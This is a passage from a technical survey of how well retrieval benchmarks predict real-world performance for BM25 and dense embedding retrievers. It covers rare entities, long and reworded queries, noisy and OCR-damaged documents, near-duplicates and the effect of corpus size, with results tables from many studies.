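Obscurity was only one cause of DPR's low accuracy. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on birthplace questions about other people, with no words shared between the training and test facts. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25, so DPR could handle unfamiliar names once it had been trained on that kind of question. Most of the gain came from retraining the passage encoder. Before the extra training, the vectors of passages about birthplaces were so close together that the retriever could hardly distinguish one person's from another's.

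Newer embedding models have closed the overall gap. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports top-20 accuracy over 21 million Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.1 | 71.2 |
| DPR | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| gte-base | 77.0 | 70.8 |
| bge-base | 82.3 | 71.0 |
| e5-base | 86.2 | 72.4 |

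A benchmark like Natural Questions gives a misleading idea of the difference between embedding models and BM25. The embedding model e5-base leads BM25 by 27 points on Natural Questions but by about one point on EntityQuestions.

An overall score can also hide results for the most obscure entities. PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has about 14,000 template questions and records each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits both datasets into three groups by entity frequency (10–100, 100–10,000, and above 10,000) and measures how often the answer appears in the first ten passages.

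| Retriever | PopQA, rarest | PopQA, middle | PopQA, most frequent | EntityQuestions, rarest | EntityQuestions, middle | EntityQuestions, most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 41.9 | 55.0 |
| BGE | 53.9 | 57.4 | 82.4 | 44.7 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 | 48.4 | 57.1 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 66.9 | 88.7 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 70.5 |

The embedding models do far worse on the rarest entities than on the most frequent ones. NV-Embed scores 35 points lower on PopQA and 23 points lower on EntityQuestions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BM25 beats every dense retriever on the rarest entities. This is clearly true on PopQA, but on EntityQuestions BM25 roughly ties with the best embedding model, trailing by one point over ten passages and leading by two over twenty.

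BM25 does better on PopQA's rarest entities than on its most frequent ones, so obscurity doesn't make a question hard for every retriever. An unusual name has a large idf weight and appears in few passages, one of which is likely to contain the answer, while a famous name appears in thousands. An embedding model has trouble with rare names instead, because they appeared seldom or never in its training data and so may do little to separate a query's vector from those of similar queries.

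These results matter more for predicting a retriever's score than for choosing a retriever. Suppose a service's users ask only about PopQA's rarest and most frequent entities. NV-Embed leads BM25 by 36.1 points on the frequent entities and trails it by 7.6 on the rare ones, so BM25 would be the better choice only if rare entities made up more than 83% of the queries. But NV-Embed scores 34.9 points lower on rare entities than on frequent ones. If rare entities made up 10% of the benchmark's queries and 60% of the service's, the benchmark would overstate NV-Embed's average score on the service by 0.5 × 34.9, or about 17 points.

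Neither study tested Qwen3-Embedding or anything later, so the best current models may do better. The weakness also isn't inherent to dense retrieval, since Zhang and colleagues raised an older model, Contriever, from 52.3 to 74.5 on PopQA's rarest group by training it on questions about obscure entities. A more basic limit is that page views and links only approximate how often people search for something. The templates also produce tidy questions, so the tests cover obscure names but not the odd wording that may come with them in real traffic.

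Some entities may be hard to retrieve for reasons that have little to do with how well known they are. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took a large random sample of Wikipedia subjects and used related subjects as queries, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular St Martin's Church. A trial succeeded if the retriever ranked the target in the top 50 of 800 candidates. The other 799 had no direct link to the query in Wikidata. Contriever succeeded in about 11% of trials, compared with 6% expected from a random ordering. For each of eight retrievers, a small model could predict an entity's success rate from its vector, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. This test uses a loose notion of relevance, since someone searching for Romanesque architecture doesn't need that particular church. But the results suggest that an embedding model can consistently miss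 certain entities, which counting how often entities are mentioned would not identify.

### Long, vague and hard queries

A tip-of-the-tongue query describes something whose name the searcher can't recall. For example, a searcher looking for the Laurel and Hardy film *Another Fine Mess* might describe a black-and-white film in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. TREC has run a competition on such queries since 2023, and results on the 2025 test set are some of the most striking recent evidence that benchmark scores don't carry over.

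Ghosh, David and Chatterjee (2026) tested two retrievers on it in *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks*. ColBERT-v2 stores one vector for each token of a document, and ConstBERT stores exactly 32 vectors per document. Both score a document by finding its most similar vector to each query token and adding up these similarities, a rule called MaxSim. The paper reports MRR@10, which gives each query 1/rank for the first relevant document, or zero if none is in the top ten, and averages over queries.

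On MS MARCO, where the median query has 6 words, ColBERT-v2 scored 39.2% and ConstBERT 39.0%. On the tip-of-the-tongue queries, with a median of 121 words, they scored 5.7% and 4.3%.

Ghosh and colleagues blame MaxSim, which gives every token the same weight, so "I think" and "maybe" count as much as "horse costume". BM25 gives common words little weight. This may be part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because both models process only the first 32 tokens of a query. When the researchers shortened the queries, ConstBERT scored 4.32% with 20 words and an identical 4.27% with 40, 60, 80, 100 or 121, as expected if the model never received the remaining words. For a sample of 100 queries, an exact search over all 6.4 million documents also scored only 5.1%. This rules out shortcuts in the index as the main cause, but the 32-token limit still applied.

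The comparison with BM25 does little to support their argument. BM25 found the right document in its first 1,000 results for 23.9% of queries, slightly fewer than ConstBERT (25.7%) and ColBERT-v2 (28.9%). BM25's result also depends heavily on its settings. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) lists two BM25 baselines on the same test, with Recall@1000 of 27.5% and 48.6%. The better one has a mean reciprocal rank of 11.1%, about twice ColBERT-v2's. The best system in the competition had a Recall@1000 of 90.5% and an nDCG@10 of 0.66, so the queries are hard for off-the-shelf retrievers but far from impossible.

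These results don't show an effect of rarity, because the queries' length and difficulty are partly by design. Of the 622 test queries, 172 came from a film forum and 150 from assessors at the US standards institute, who looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films until they recognised one they couldn't name. Language models wrote the other 300, starting from Wikipedia articles. The assessors had a progress bar that turned green only after 300 characters, and the language models had instructions to write about 200 words and make the answer hard for search engines to find.

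A 121-word query is almost certain to be unique, as is nearly every long message to a chatbot, but this does not show how often people have this kind of need. The existence of several busy forums suggests that the need is not unusual. The test shows that a retriever can do well on short questions and fail on long descriptions, which matters to any service that receives many long descriptions.

Hard queries can be short. Killingback and Zamani collected eight kinds of complex query, including legal questions about a particular US state and patient histories to match with clinical trials. The best model averaged an nDCG@10 of only 0.346. Queries that combine categories, such as "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films", had the lowest top score of the eight kinds, and they average 47 characters. Many pages match some of the words but satisfy only half of the request.

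### Rare wordings of common questions

Counts of rare strings may exaggerate the problem, because embedding models match queries to passages by vector similarity. If the query about the PR card gets a vector close to that of "can permanent residents get osap", the two will retrieve much the same passages, even if nobody has typed the first one before. By this argument, a benchmark of common queries can stand in for a large part of the tail.

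Earlier studies found that dense retrievers performed poorly on queries with typos. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* repeated the test on newer models by introducing one typo into each query. On MS MARCO, Contriever lost about 42% of its nDCG@10, while three general-purpose models built on language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6–12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, recent models that specialise in reasoning, improved less and lost about 27%.

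Fragments lower scores even less, with a drop of 3–10% on MS MARCO when words such as "the" and "does" were removed. In the same study's breakdown by query type, Qwen3 has a higher estimated score on keyword searches and other non-questions (50.6) than on questions of fact (46.5), while BM25 scores only 21.8 on the non-questions. MS MARCO removed non-questions, so it may well have dropped some of the queries that are easier for a good embedding model.

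Changes in wording reduce scores more. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the models' scores by 22–27% on MS MARCO, and automatic paraphrasing lowered them by 13–20%. Longer queries were less affected, presumably because the remaining words conveyed the meaning. On HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, paraphrasing lowered scores by only about 3%.

However, these figures probably overstate the harm from a faithful rewording, because the software often reworded queries badly. In one of the study's examples, "when did the apple iphone se come out" became "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". In another, a question about King, a character in the Tekken video games, became one about "the King of Tekken", so a retriever that returns different results for the new version has not necessarily made a mistake.

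Rewordings by people avoid this problem, and they also seem to hurt performance. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems in which a language model decides when to search. With Contriever as the retriever and Llama-3.1-8B writing the answers, accuracy on one set of multi-step questions fell from 37.6% to 17.9% when people reworded them, and to 23.0% with spelling errors. But Contriever was also the model most affected by typos on MS MARCO, and errors can come from the language model as well as the search, so the result is more a warning about whole systems than a measurement of current retrievers.

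When queries are rare only in their wording, the effect on a benchmark average is likely to be modest. Suppose a retriever scores 0.40 on ordinary wordings and 15% less, 0.34, on unusual ones. If unusual wordings make up 10% of the benchmark and 60% of the traffic, the benchmark average is too high by 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.03. The same mismatch for obscure entities made NV-Embed's average on PopQA too high by 0.17.

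A live search engine can learn from what thousands of earlier users clicked for common queries, but it has no such record for a new query, which is another reason it may do worse on rare ones. Testing the retriever alone does not measure this difference.

A service can find out how much of its tail is only variation in wording by applying the Good-Turing estimate to meanings instead of strings. If 4,500 of the 6,000 singletons have the same meaning as another query in the sample, 1,500 are left, and the chance that the next query has a new meaning is about 15%, not 60%. The result depends on how the service decides that two queries mean the same thing. Grouping them by embedding similarity could put "where was arve furset born" together with the same question about another Norwegian musician, even though the two need different passages. Dense retrievers make the same kind of mistake with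 obscure names.

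## Noisy documents

A corpus may have only one or two pages that give Arve Furset's birthplace. If the software that stored those pages damaged them, a retriever can miss the answer however well it handles rare names. The answer to a common question is usually on many other pages, so the retriever can still find it.

A noisy document is one whose stored text represents its content badly. Extraction software leaves menus in a page's text or drops its tables, and text recognition misreads scanned letters. Site owners add noise when they copy each other's pages or pad their own to rank higher in search results. Language models write pages that read well but may be wrong. The search service also adds noise when it cuts a page into passages that make little sense alone.

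Researchers also use "noise" for documents that have no defects. *ACoRN* (2025), a paper on condensing search results for language models, counts any document that is on the query's topic but lacks the answer as noise. By that definition, a well-written page about repaying OSAP loans is noise when someone asks who qualifies, but an excellent result when someone asks about repayment. Clean benchmarks contain many such documents, and ranking them below the real answers is a large part of what nDCG@10 tests. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026), by contrast, uses conversational text chosen without regard to any query as noise, which makes up as much as 15% of the corpus. A misread scan is noise in this second sense because the errors are there regardless of the query.

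### From raw HTML to stored passages

Suppose Ontario's student aid site answers the OSAP query in a table, with one row each for citizens, permanent residents and protected persons. The answer can be lost at any step between the site and the index.

A crawler first downloads a page's HTML, which doesn't contain a table's data if a script adds it when the page opens in a browser. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives this as one reason for building a system that searches screenshots of web pages instead of their text.

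The next step removes boilerplate, such as menus, footers and cookie notices. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes how one system cleans university admissions pages. It drops page elements with names like "nav" or "footer", and blocks of text that appear word for word on, say, more than half of an institution's pages. It also drops or downgrades regions with many links per word. These rules are sensible, but any of them could delete the answer. If the student aid site prints "permanent residents can apply" at the top of most pages, the rule against repeated text removes the line everywhere. If each row of the table links to a page with more details, the rule against link-heavy regions may drop or downgrade the table.

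A table that survives this step may still be lost or damaged when the document is converted to plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used conversion programs. jusText generally removes tables, resiliparse keeps them as spaced-out text but sometimes merges columns, and trafilatura converts them to a standard table format but sometimes loses cell contents.

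Finally, the service cuts the text into passages short enough for its embedding model. The limit is roughly 500 tokens for the model in *SPIRE* (2026). If the cut falls just below the table's heading, one passage identifies the table as being about OSAP, and the next lists permanent residents as eligible without mentioning what for.

Extraction software can also keep too much. *UniACE* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes a live page that came back as about 13,000 characters, with navigation text before the article. At four characters per token, that is six or seven passages, and the first could contain only menu text. *ReScraper* (2026) therefore scores extractors separately on keeping all the main content and leaving out boilerplate. What counts as main content depends on the page, and on a forum it includes users' comments.

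Menus left in a page's text lower its rank in BM25 because the formula penalizes length. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, if a menu triples the length of an average-length page, the contribution of a word that occurs once falls from 1.0 to 0.73 times its weight. And if the menu on every page of a site contains "OSAP", the word no longer helps distinguish between pages in a search of that site. In an embedding model that averages token vectors, two-thirds of the vectors averaged for the same page would come from the menu.

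### The same content, clean and damaged

*Web2Text* (2018) tested boilerplate removal on ClueWeb12, a crawl of 733 million web pages, using 50 queries from a TREC competition. It compared retrieval on the raw pages with retrieval on the output of seven cleaning programs. One standard word-based method scored an nDCG of 0.459 on the raw pages and 0.578 after cleaning with Web2Text, the program the paper introduces. Four of the programs removed too much and lowered the score, to 0.417 at worst. A second word-based method scored below the first on all eight versions of the corpus. The choice of cleaning program therefore changed the first method's score by up to 0.16 but didn't change which method scored higher. The two methods are so similar, though, that this is a weak test of whether rankings hold.

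The choice of parser matters even for Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues converted its seven million articles to text with two parsers and searched both versions. On Natural Questions, Recall@3 was 48.6% with mwparserfromhell and 45.8% with trafilatura. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, trafilatura scored higher, 77.4% to 74.2%. The parser had a larger effect on a language model's answers to SimpleQA, which were correct 71.6% of the time with trafilatura's text and 60.7% with mwparserfromhell's. A retriever can find the right article even when the parser has dropped the sentence with the answer, so retrieval scores may understate the harm from parsing errors.

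Scans and many PDFs go through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. If OCR has an independent 5% chance of misreading each character, it has a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of reading all nine letters of "permanent" correctly. At a 20% error rate, that chance falls to 13%. BM25 can't match a misspelled word to its correct spelling, and an embedding model has to represent the word from unfamiliar fragments. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) cites an earlier finding that retrieval begins to get worse once 5% of words contain an error.

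The most detailed evidence comes from *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces OHRBench, a benchmark built from 1,261 PDFs in seven fields, including law, finance and newspapers. Human annotators corrected the text of all 8,561 pages, and GPT-4o wrote questions from the corrected text. The retrieval score is the share of the evidence text that appears in the first two retrieved passages, averaged over BM25 and the embedding model BGE-M3.

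| Source of the text | All questions | Plain text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | 70.0 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 74.6 | 59.8 | 38.2 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 75.2 | 57.8 | 19.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.8 | 68.2 | 57.7 | 45.1 |
| Nougat | 40.9 | 59.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 |

With the best OCR system for each kind of content, the score drops by 6 points on plain text, 10 on tables and 25 on charts. The score doesn't separate text that OCR lost from text that the retriever ranked too low. Marker and Nougat cannot read charts, so much of their loss on chart questions happened before either retriever ran. In another test, on artificially damaged page images, BGE-M3 and BM25 both got steadily worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being better at matching meaning does not protect a dense retriever against misread text.

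It is harder to say whether noise changes which retriever is best. *Retrieval or Representation?* (Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) kept BM25 fixed and varied the text it searched, using documents in 15 languages from a public benchmark. On the benchmark's own text, BM25 ranked the right page in its top five for 73.9% of queries, behind the best text embedding model at 79.8%. With better OCR and processing suited to each language, BM25 reached 82.8%.

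The comparison favored BM25, because the embedding model was still searching the old text and the researchers chose BM25's settings for each language by its score on the test itself. Arabic and Japanese account for more than half of the gain, and some of that comes from splitting their text into words properly rather than from reading it more accurately. Still, a six-point leaderboard gap between two retrievers can evidently depend on the text they both search.

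*Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of ancient Greek papyri, tuned BM25 on clean text, and the best setting matched sequences of six letters. This setting was perfect on clean text, but with 30% of characters misread, its recall in the top 20 fell to 0.29. Ranking by edit distance, the number of letter changes needed to turn one string into another, scored 0.51. Few services have text that bad, but any team that tunes a retriever only on clean text could also choose a setting that does poorly on noisy text.

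The most alarming figures come from *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), which tested retrievers on BEIR documents altered in 18 ways, including typos, inserted text and deletions. Five embedding models kept only 39–46% of their clean nDCG@10, and BM25 kept 24%. These results don't support the paper's broad conclusion that models which do well on BEIR fail under realistic conditions. Some of the edits reverse a document's meaning, so a retriever arguably should rank it lower. The harmonic mean used to average the results also exaggerates the damage, because a single low value pulls it down sharply. A model that kept 90% of its score under 17 alterations and 5% under the last would get 46%.

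### Passages cut from their context

ConTEB, a public benchmark, tests how well retrievers handle passages that depend on the rest of their document. Eslami and colleagues used it to compare two versions of their larger model. The ordinary version embeds each passage alone. The contextual version processes the whole document before computing a vector for each passage, so the vector for a row about permanent residents can contain some information from the heading about OSAP.

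The ordinary version averaged an nDCG@10 of 58.8 and the contextual one 82.0. On insurance documents, they scored 15.0 and 100. On questions about COVID-19, the ordinary version scored slightly higher, 63.8 to 62.2. Part of the average gain may come from the contextual version's training on ConTEB's own training data. But Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which also embeds each passage alone, scored only 14.2 on the insurance set. ConTEB is designed to test the use of context, so it is better evidence of how much damage cutting documents into passages can do than of how often that damage occurs.

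### Near-duplicates and spam

Near-duplicates harm the list of results as a whole more than they harm any single result. If ten sites copy one article and a retriever ranks all ten copies at the top, ordinary scoring gives full credit for every copy, even though a reader learns nothing after the first.

*The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes a query in ClueWeb09, an earlier crawl, with 47 relevant documents, 40 of which are near-duplicates of the same Wikipedia article. A retriever that returned ten of those copies would score a perfect 1.0 on nDCG@10 if all the labels had the same grade. Bernstein and Zobel proposed counting a document as irrelevant if the user has already seen a near-duplicate of it. Under that rule, only the first copy counts, out of eight distinct relevant results, and the score falls to 0.25.

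TREC's deep learning track, which used passages from MS MARCO, had the same problem. In earlier years, the organisers left near-duplicates in the results and sometimes judged several copies of one passage. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), judges instead labelled one passage from each group of copies, and the organisers then either removed the other copies from the results or gave them the same label.

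Spam differs from other noise because spammers adapt to the ranking method. Repeating a word raises a page's BM25 score only a little, while adding different words that people might search for raises it more, so a page that lists every loan, province and immigration status can match thousands of queries. Against an embedding model, a spammer would do better to write fluent text that resembles an answer. After TREC's 2009 web competition, researchers at the University of Waterloo found that a simple spam filter improved nearly all of the submitted results. But any fixed corpus contains only the tricks that worked on search engines when it was collected.

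### Text written by language models

Machine-written text isn't noisy in itself, and a language model's clear summary may be more useful than a rambling original. But retrievers may favour the style of machine-written text and so rank fluent but wrong pages above accurate ones.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets derived from BEIR that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions meant to keep the same meaning. They calculated each kind's share of the top five results, weighting higher ranks more heavily, and subtracted the machine share from the human share. A result of −0.10 means 45% human and 55% machine.

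The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels such as MS MARCO's all favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though often only slightly. DRAGON, for example, scored −0.083 on MS MARCO, a split of about 54% to 46%. General-purpose embedding models showed no common pattern. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human writing on 12.

To test whether the labels cause the preference, Huang and colleagues trained three other retrievers further on MS MARCO. On that dataset, Contriever's preference for human writing fell from 0.280, a clear preference, to 0.012, almost none. The researchers suggest that passages labelled relevant, like machine-written text, tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages, and that retrievers learn to score predictable text higher. However, predictability explains only about 0.1% of the variation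 in retrieval scores, so other features of style probably matter more.

Both versions of a passage are supposed to answer the query equally well, so the experiment shows a preference for a style, not a loss of accuracy. It also covers only retrievers from 2020 to 2024. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word matching also has preferences, which vary.

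### How clean the benchmark corpora are

Five of BEIR's original 18 datasets contain text from Wikipedia, and five contain scientific papers, mostly as titles and abstracts. The other eight consist of news, tweets, forum posts and arguments from debate sites. Some of these contain slang and bad spelling, but the text in all 18 is ready to index, with no HTML to parse or scans to read. Half of the ten retrieval tasks in MTEB's current English version use Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the other half use forum posts and arguments. BEIR dates from 2021, so it contains very little text written by language models.

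Benchmark builders remove more of the noise when they choose documents. MS MARCO's passages come from pages that Bing returned for real questions, so any spam that Bing filtered out of its results is also missing from the corpus. When Enevoldsen and colleagues shrank MTEB's larger corpora, they kept documents that at least one of three retrievers ranked highly for some test query. This removes junk that no retriever would return, but keeps any that ranked highly.

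Public datasets still contain some noise. Hong and colleagues describe them as artificially clean without measuring this, but when they inspected a Wikipedia dataset from MTEB, they found passages with incomplete sentences or missing context. One passage describes a sand bank and a heron, while its query asks about the setting of a document called "Lotería", a title the passage never mentions. Eslami and colleagues used another Wikipedia corpus, split into 24.8 million passages of 100 words each, so a passage may end in the middle of a topic.

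Noise also affected a well-known BEIR result, that BM25 beat every dense retriever on the argument dataset Touché. The dataset contains many fragments too short to be arguments, and Thakur and other colleagues found in 2024 that dense retrievers tended to rank these highly. Removing the fragments and filling in missing labels narrowed BM25's lead but did not end it. MTEB's current English version uses the cleaned dataset, which compares retrievers more fairly on arguments but no longer tests whether they can avoid fragments.

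### Whether good extraction is enough

A team with a well-run pipeline can reply that the extraction software should handle noise. If that software and a good filter remove the noise before indexing, the retriever searches clean text, and a clean benchmark tests it fairly.

A clean benchmark is probably a reasonable way to choose between retrievers for English articles, but it is a poor guide to how well any of them will do on tables, charts and scans. Even the best OCR in OHRBench lowered scores on plain text by 6 points, and the strongest evidence that noise can reverse a ranking comes from badly misread papyri. In Perplexity's tests, Eslami and colleagues never compare clean and damaged versions of the same pages, so nobody can tell how much of their model's lead comes from handling noise.

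Extraction also goes wrong on pages that look easy. An HTML parser described in *AICC* (2025) scored 0.82 out of 1 for agreement with human annotations on 7,887 web pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows errors on undamaged pages, including a missing list of laboratory equipment and a pressure value wrong by six orders of magnitude. A retriever would probably still find the passage with the wrong pressure because the surrounding words are intact. The retrieval score would not change, but a language model could repeat the error in its answer.

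Li and colleagues also passed the output of their three extractors through the same quality filter and deduplication, as if to prepare training data for a language model. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. A search service with a similarly strict filter could therefore lose many usable pages because of the extractor it uses. Losing one of a hundred pages about OSAP would hardly matter, but a query about Arve Furset would go unanswered if the only relevant page were lost.

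## Corpus size and missing relevance labels

A retriever's score could fall from 0.6 on a BEIR dataset to 0.3 on a web crawl even if every page in the crawl were clean, so the drop alone doesn't show that the retriever struggles with messy pages. A crawl is much larger than most benchmark corpora, so it contains more pages that can outrank the right one. People have also judged only a tiny fraction of its pages for relevance, and scoring counts the rest as wrong, even those that answer the query.

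### Why a larger corpus is harder to search

Suppose a query has one relevant document, and every other document has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring higher. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, an average of 0.1 documents outrank the relevant one, so it comes first in about nine searches out of ten. In a corpus of 30 million, about 30 outrank it, which puts it near rank 31. The query's nDCG@10 is zero, although its Recall@1000 is still 1.

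The argument comes from Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*. If p is the chance that a single wrong document outranks the right one, and the corpus has n documents, the chance of at least one such intruder is

1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p at one in a million, this is about 10% for 100,000 documents, 63% for a million and practically 100% for 30 million.

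The average of 30 intruders is correct as long as the average chance is one in a million. The formula also assumes that every document has the same chance and that the chances are independent, which isn't true of real documents. Ten copies of a page about Quebec's student aid will probably either all outrank Ontario's page or all rank below it. The chance also varies between queries. If p is zero for nine queries in ten and one in 100,000 for the tenth, the average number of intruders in a corpus of 30 million is still 30, but nine queries in ten have the right document on top and the tenth has an average of 300 intruders.

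Reimers and Gurevych also link p to the number of dimensions in an embedding. If all vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and a wrong document outranks the right one when it falls inside a cap centered on the query, with the right document on its edge. If document vectors were spread evenly, p would be the cap's share of the sphere's surface, which shrinks as dimensions are added. When the right document is 60 degrees from the query, the cap covers a third of a circle, a quarter of an ordinary sphere, and less than a billionth of a sphere in 128 dimensions. For real embeddings, p is far higher because the vectors are concentrated in a small part of the space.

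### How scores change as a corpus grows

To measure the effect, Reimers and Gurevych started with an index of the 7,433 passages labelled relevant to MS MARCO's 6,980 development queries, then added random passages from the same corpus until the index held all 8.8 million. They compared BM25 with small embedding models they had trained, some with "hard negatives", which are passages that resemble an answer but have no relevance label. The table gives MRR@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

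| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| 128 dimensions, no hard negatives | 87.5 | 68.6 | 39.8 | 15.7 |
| 768 dimensions, no hard negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| 128 dimensions, hard negatives | 90.3 | 77.9 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| 768 dimensions, hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

When trained without hard negatives, the larger embedding model leads BM25 by 9 points on the smallest index and is level with it on the full one. When trained with them, it leads by about 11 points on both. Reimers and Gurevych say that the gap also closes with hard negatives, but they compare error rates, which look alike when both systems fail on most queries. The number of dimensions also matters less than the theory suggests. Going from 128 to 768 adds only 1 to 2.5 points at any index size, while hard negatives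 add 11 points on the full index.

Some of the fall could come from good passages that have no label. To rule out missing labels as the whole explanation, Reimers and Gurevych replaced the added passages with random strings of letters, which can't answer any query. With 100 million strings in the index, the 768-dimensional model trained on hard negatives ranked at least one string above the right passage for 7.0% of queries, while BM25 never did. With 100,000 strings, the model's failure rate was 2.1%. If every query had the same chance of failure, a thousandfold increase in strings would have raised that rate to almost 100%, so the failures must be concentrated in a small group of queries.

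Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026), in *FORMBENCH*, tested newer models on patents for formulations such as paints, drugs and foods. A language model wrote each of the 5,459 test queries from a single passage, and only that passage counts as right in the main score. They varied how many other passages the models had to search, and fine-tuned some of the models on 44,413 further queries of the same kind. The table shows nDCG@10. The other passages are random ones from other patents in the first three columns of scores, and come from the same broad field of chemistry as the right passage in the last.

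| Retriever | About 23,000 random | About 749,000 random | Full random corpus, 997,000 | Same field, 994,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.341 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.538 | – | 0.183 | 0.006 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.497 | 0.235 | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.518 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.232 |
| Nomic, fine-tuned | 0.718 | 0.462 | 0.436 | 0.367 |
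| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, fine-tuned | 0.746 | 0.512 | 0.484 | 0.409 |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.467 | 0.375 |

As the corpus grows from 23,000 to 749,000 passages, Voyage-3.5 loses 82% of its score and the fine-tuned Qwen3 model loses 31%. Voyage-4-large beats the original Qwen3 model on the smallest corpus, 0.538 to 0.518, but loses to it on the full one, 0.183 to 0.265. A team that tested these two only on 23,000 passages would have picked the worse model for a large service. Testing at several corpus sizes, as Perplexity does in its internal benchmarks, would have revealed the reversal.

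The last two columns have almost the same number of passages, so the difference between them comes from what the passages are about. For OpenAI's model, subject matter affects the score more than corpus size does. However, its drop from 0.213 to 0.009 is so steep that the experiment needs repeating before anyone generalizes from it, since the same model scores 0.780 on a test with 69,457 passages from chemistry papers. The harder corpus also includes every other passage from the patent that contains the answer. Some of those passages may also answer the query, but they count as wrong. BM25's strong results are expected because the queries tend to reuse words from their source passages.

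Training may explain some of the loss. A dense retriever usually learns by comparing the right document with a limited number of wrong ones, but in use it has to find the right document in the whole corpus. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the resulting error grows with log(N/K), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and K the number compared in training. The proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, so the paper's experiment is better evidence than its theorem. With the training budget fixed, adding candidate documents from Natural Questions lowered the share of queries with the right document in first place from 52.4% to 45.5%. Hard negatives did not help in this set-up. When they made up half of the wrong documents in training, the share was only 39.5% before any candidates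 were added.

A larger corpus can also raise a score. *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* reports that precision at K, the share of the first K results that are relevant, rose substantially for participants in a TREC competition when they moved from a sample to the full collection. One likely reason is that the full collection has more relevant documents. If a sample has five pages about OSAP eligibility, at most half of the first ten results can be relevant, but a collection ten times as large may have fifty such pages. The larger collection doesn't help the query about Arve Furset's birthplace unless one of the new pages mentions it. Growth may therefore raise scores for common subjects and lower them for obscure ones.

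### Shrinking a corpus

The easiest way to shrink a corpus is to keep the relevant documents and a random sample of the rest, but random documents are usually too easy to reject. *Corpus Subsampling* (Fröbe, Parry et al., 2025) illustrates this with ClueWeb09, a crawl of a billion pages. The systems in a TREC competition together placed an average of about 9,300 different pages in their top tens for one year's queries. A random sample of 10,000 pages would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 of them.

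Sampling all documents at random, including the relevant ones, can make rankings based on the first few results unreliable. *GenTREC* (2025) drew 100 samples of 96,196 documents from a TREC news collection about 5.5 times as large and ranked the same systems on each. For precision in the first 100 results, the ranking had an average Kendall's τ of 0.91 with the ranking on the full collection. For precision in the first ten, τ was 0.23, meaning that about 62% of pairs of systems kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. Such a sample leaves out more than four-fifths of the relevant documents, so a system's top ten depends heavily on which ones remain.

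MTEB keeps difficult documents instead. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this approach on Natural Questions, which has about one relevant document per query, and on TREC-COVID, which has hundreds. With more than 100 difficult documents per query, scores and rankings stayed close to the originals. At 100 or fewer, the TREC-COVID ranking became unstable. The final benchmark keeps 250 per query, which leaves some margin but can only reproduce the difficulty of the original corpus. A sample from five million documents lacks the additional difficult documents that a retriever would have to rank in a corpus of a billion.

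"Nano" sets are smaller still, with about 50 to 200 queries and 1,000 to 10,000 documents each in *HAKARI-Bench*. For the sets built from MTEB, *HAKARI-Bench* keeps all the relevant documents for the chosen queries, adds documents explicitly labelled irrelevant, and fills the remaining places in the order of the original corpus. The absolute scores are unreliable, averaging about 7 points below the official results on multilingual MTEB and about 7 points above them on English MTEB. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, models with official scores ranging from 27.5 to 92.9 all score between 74.1 and 99.1.

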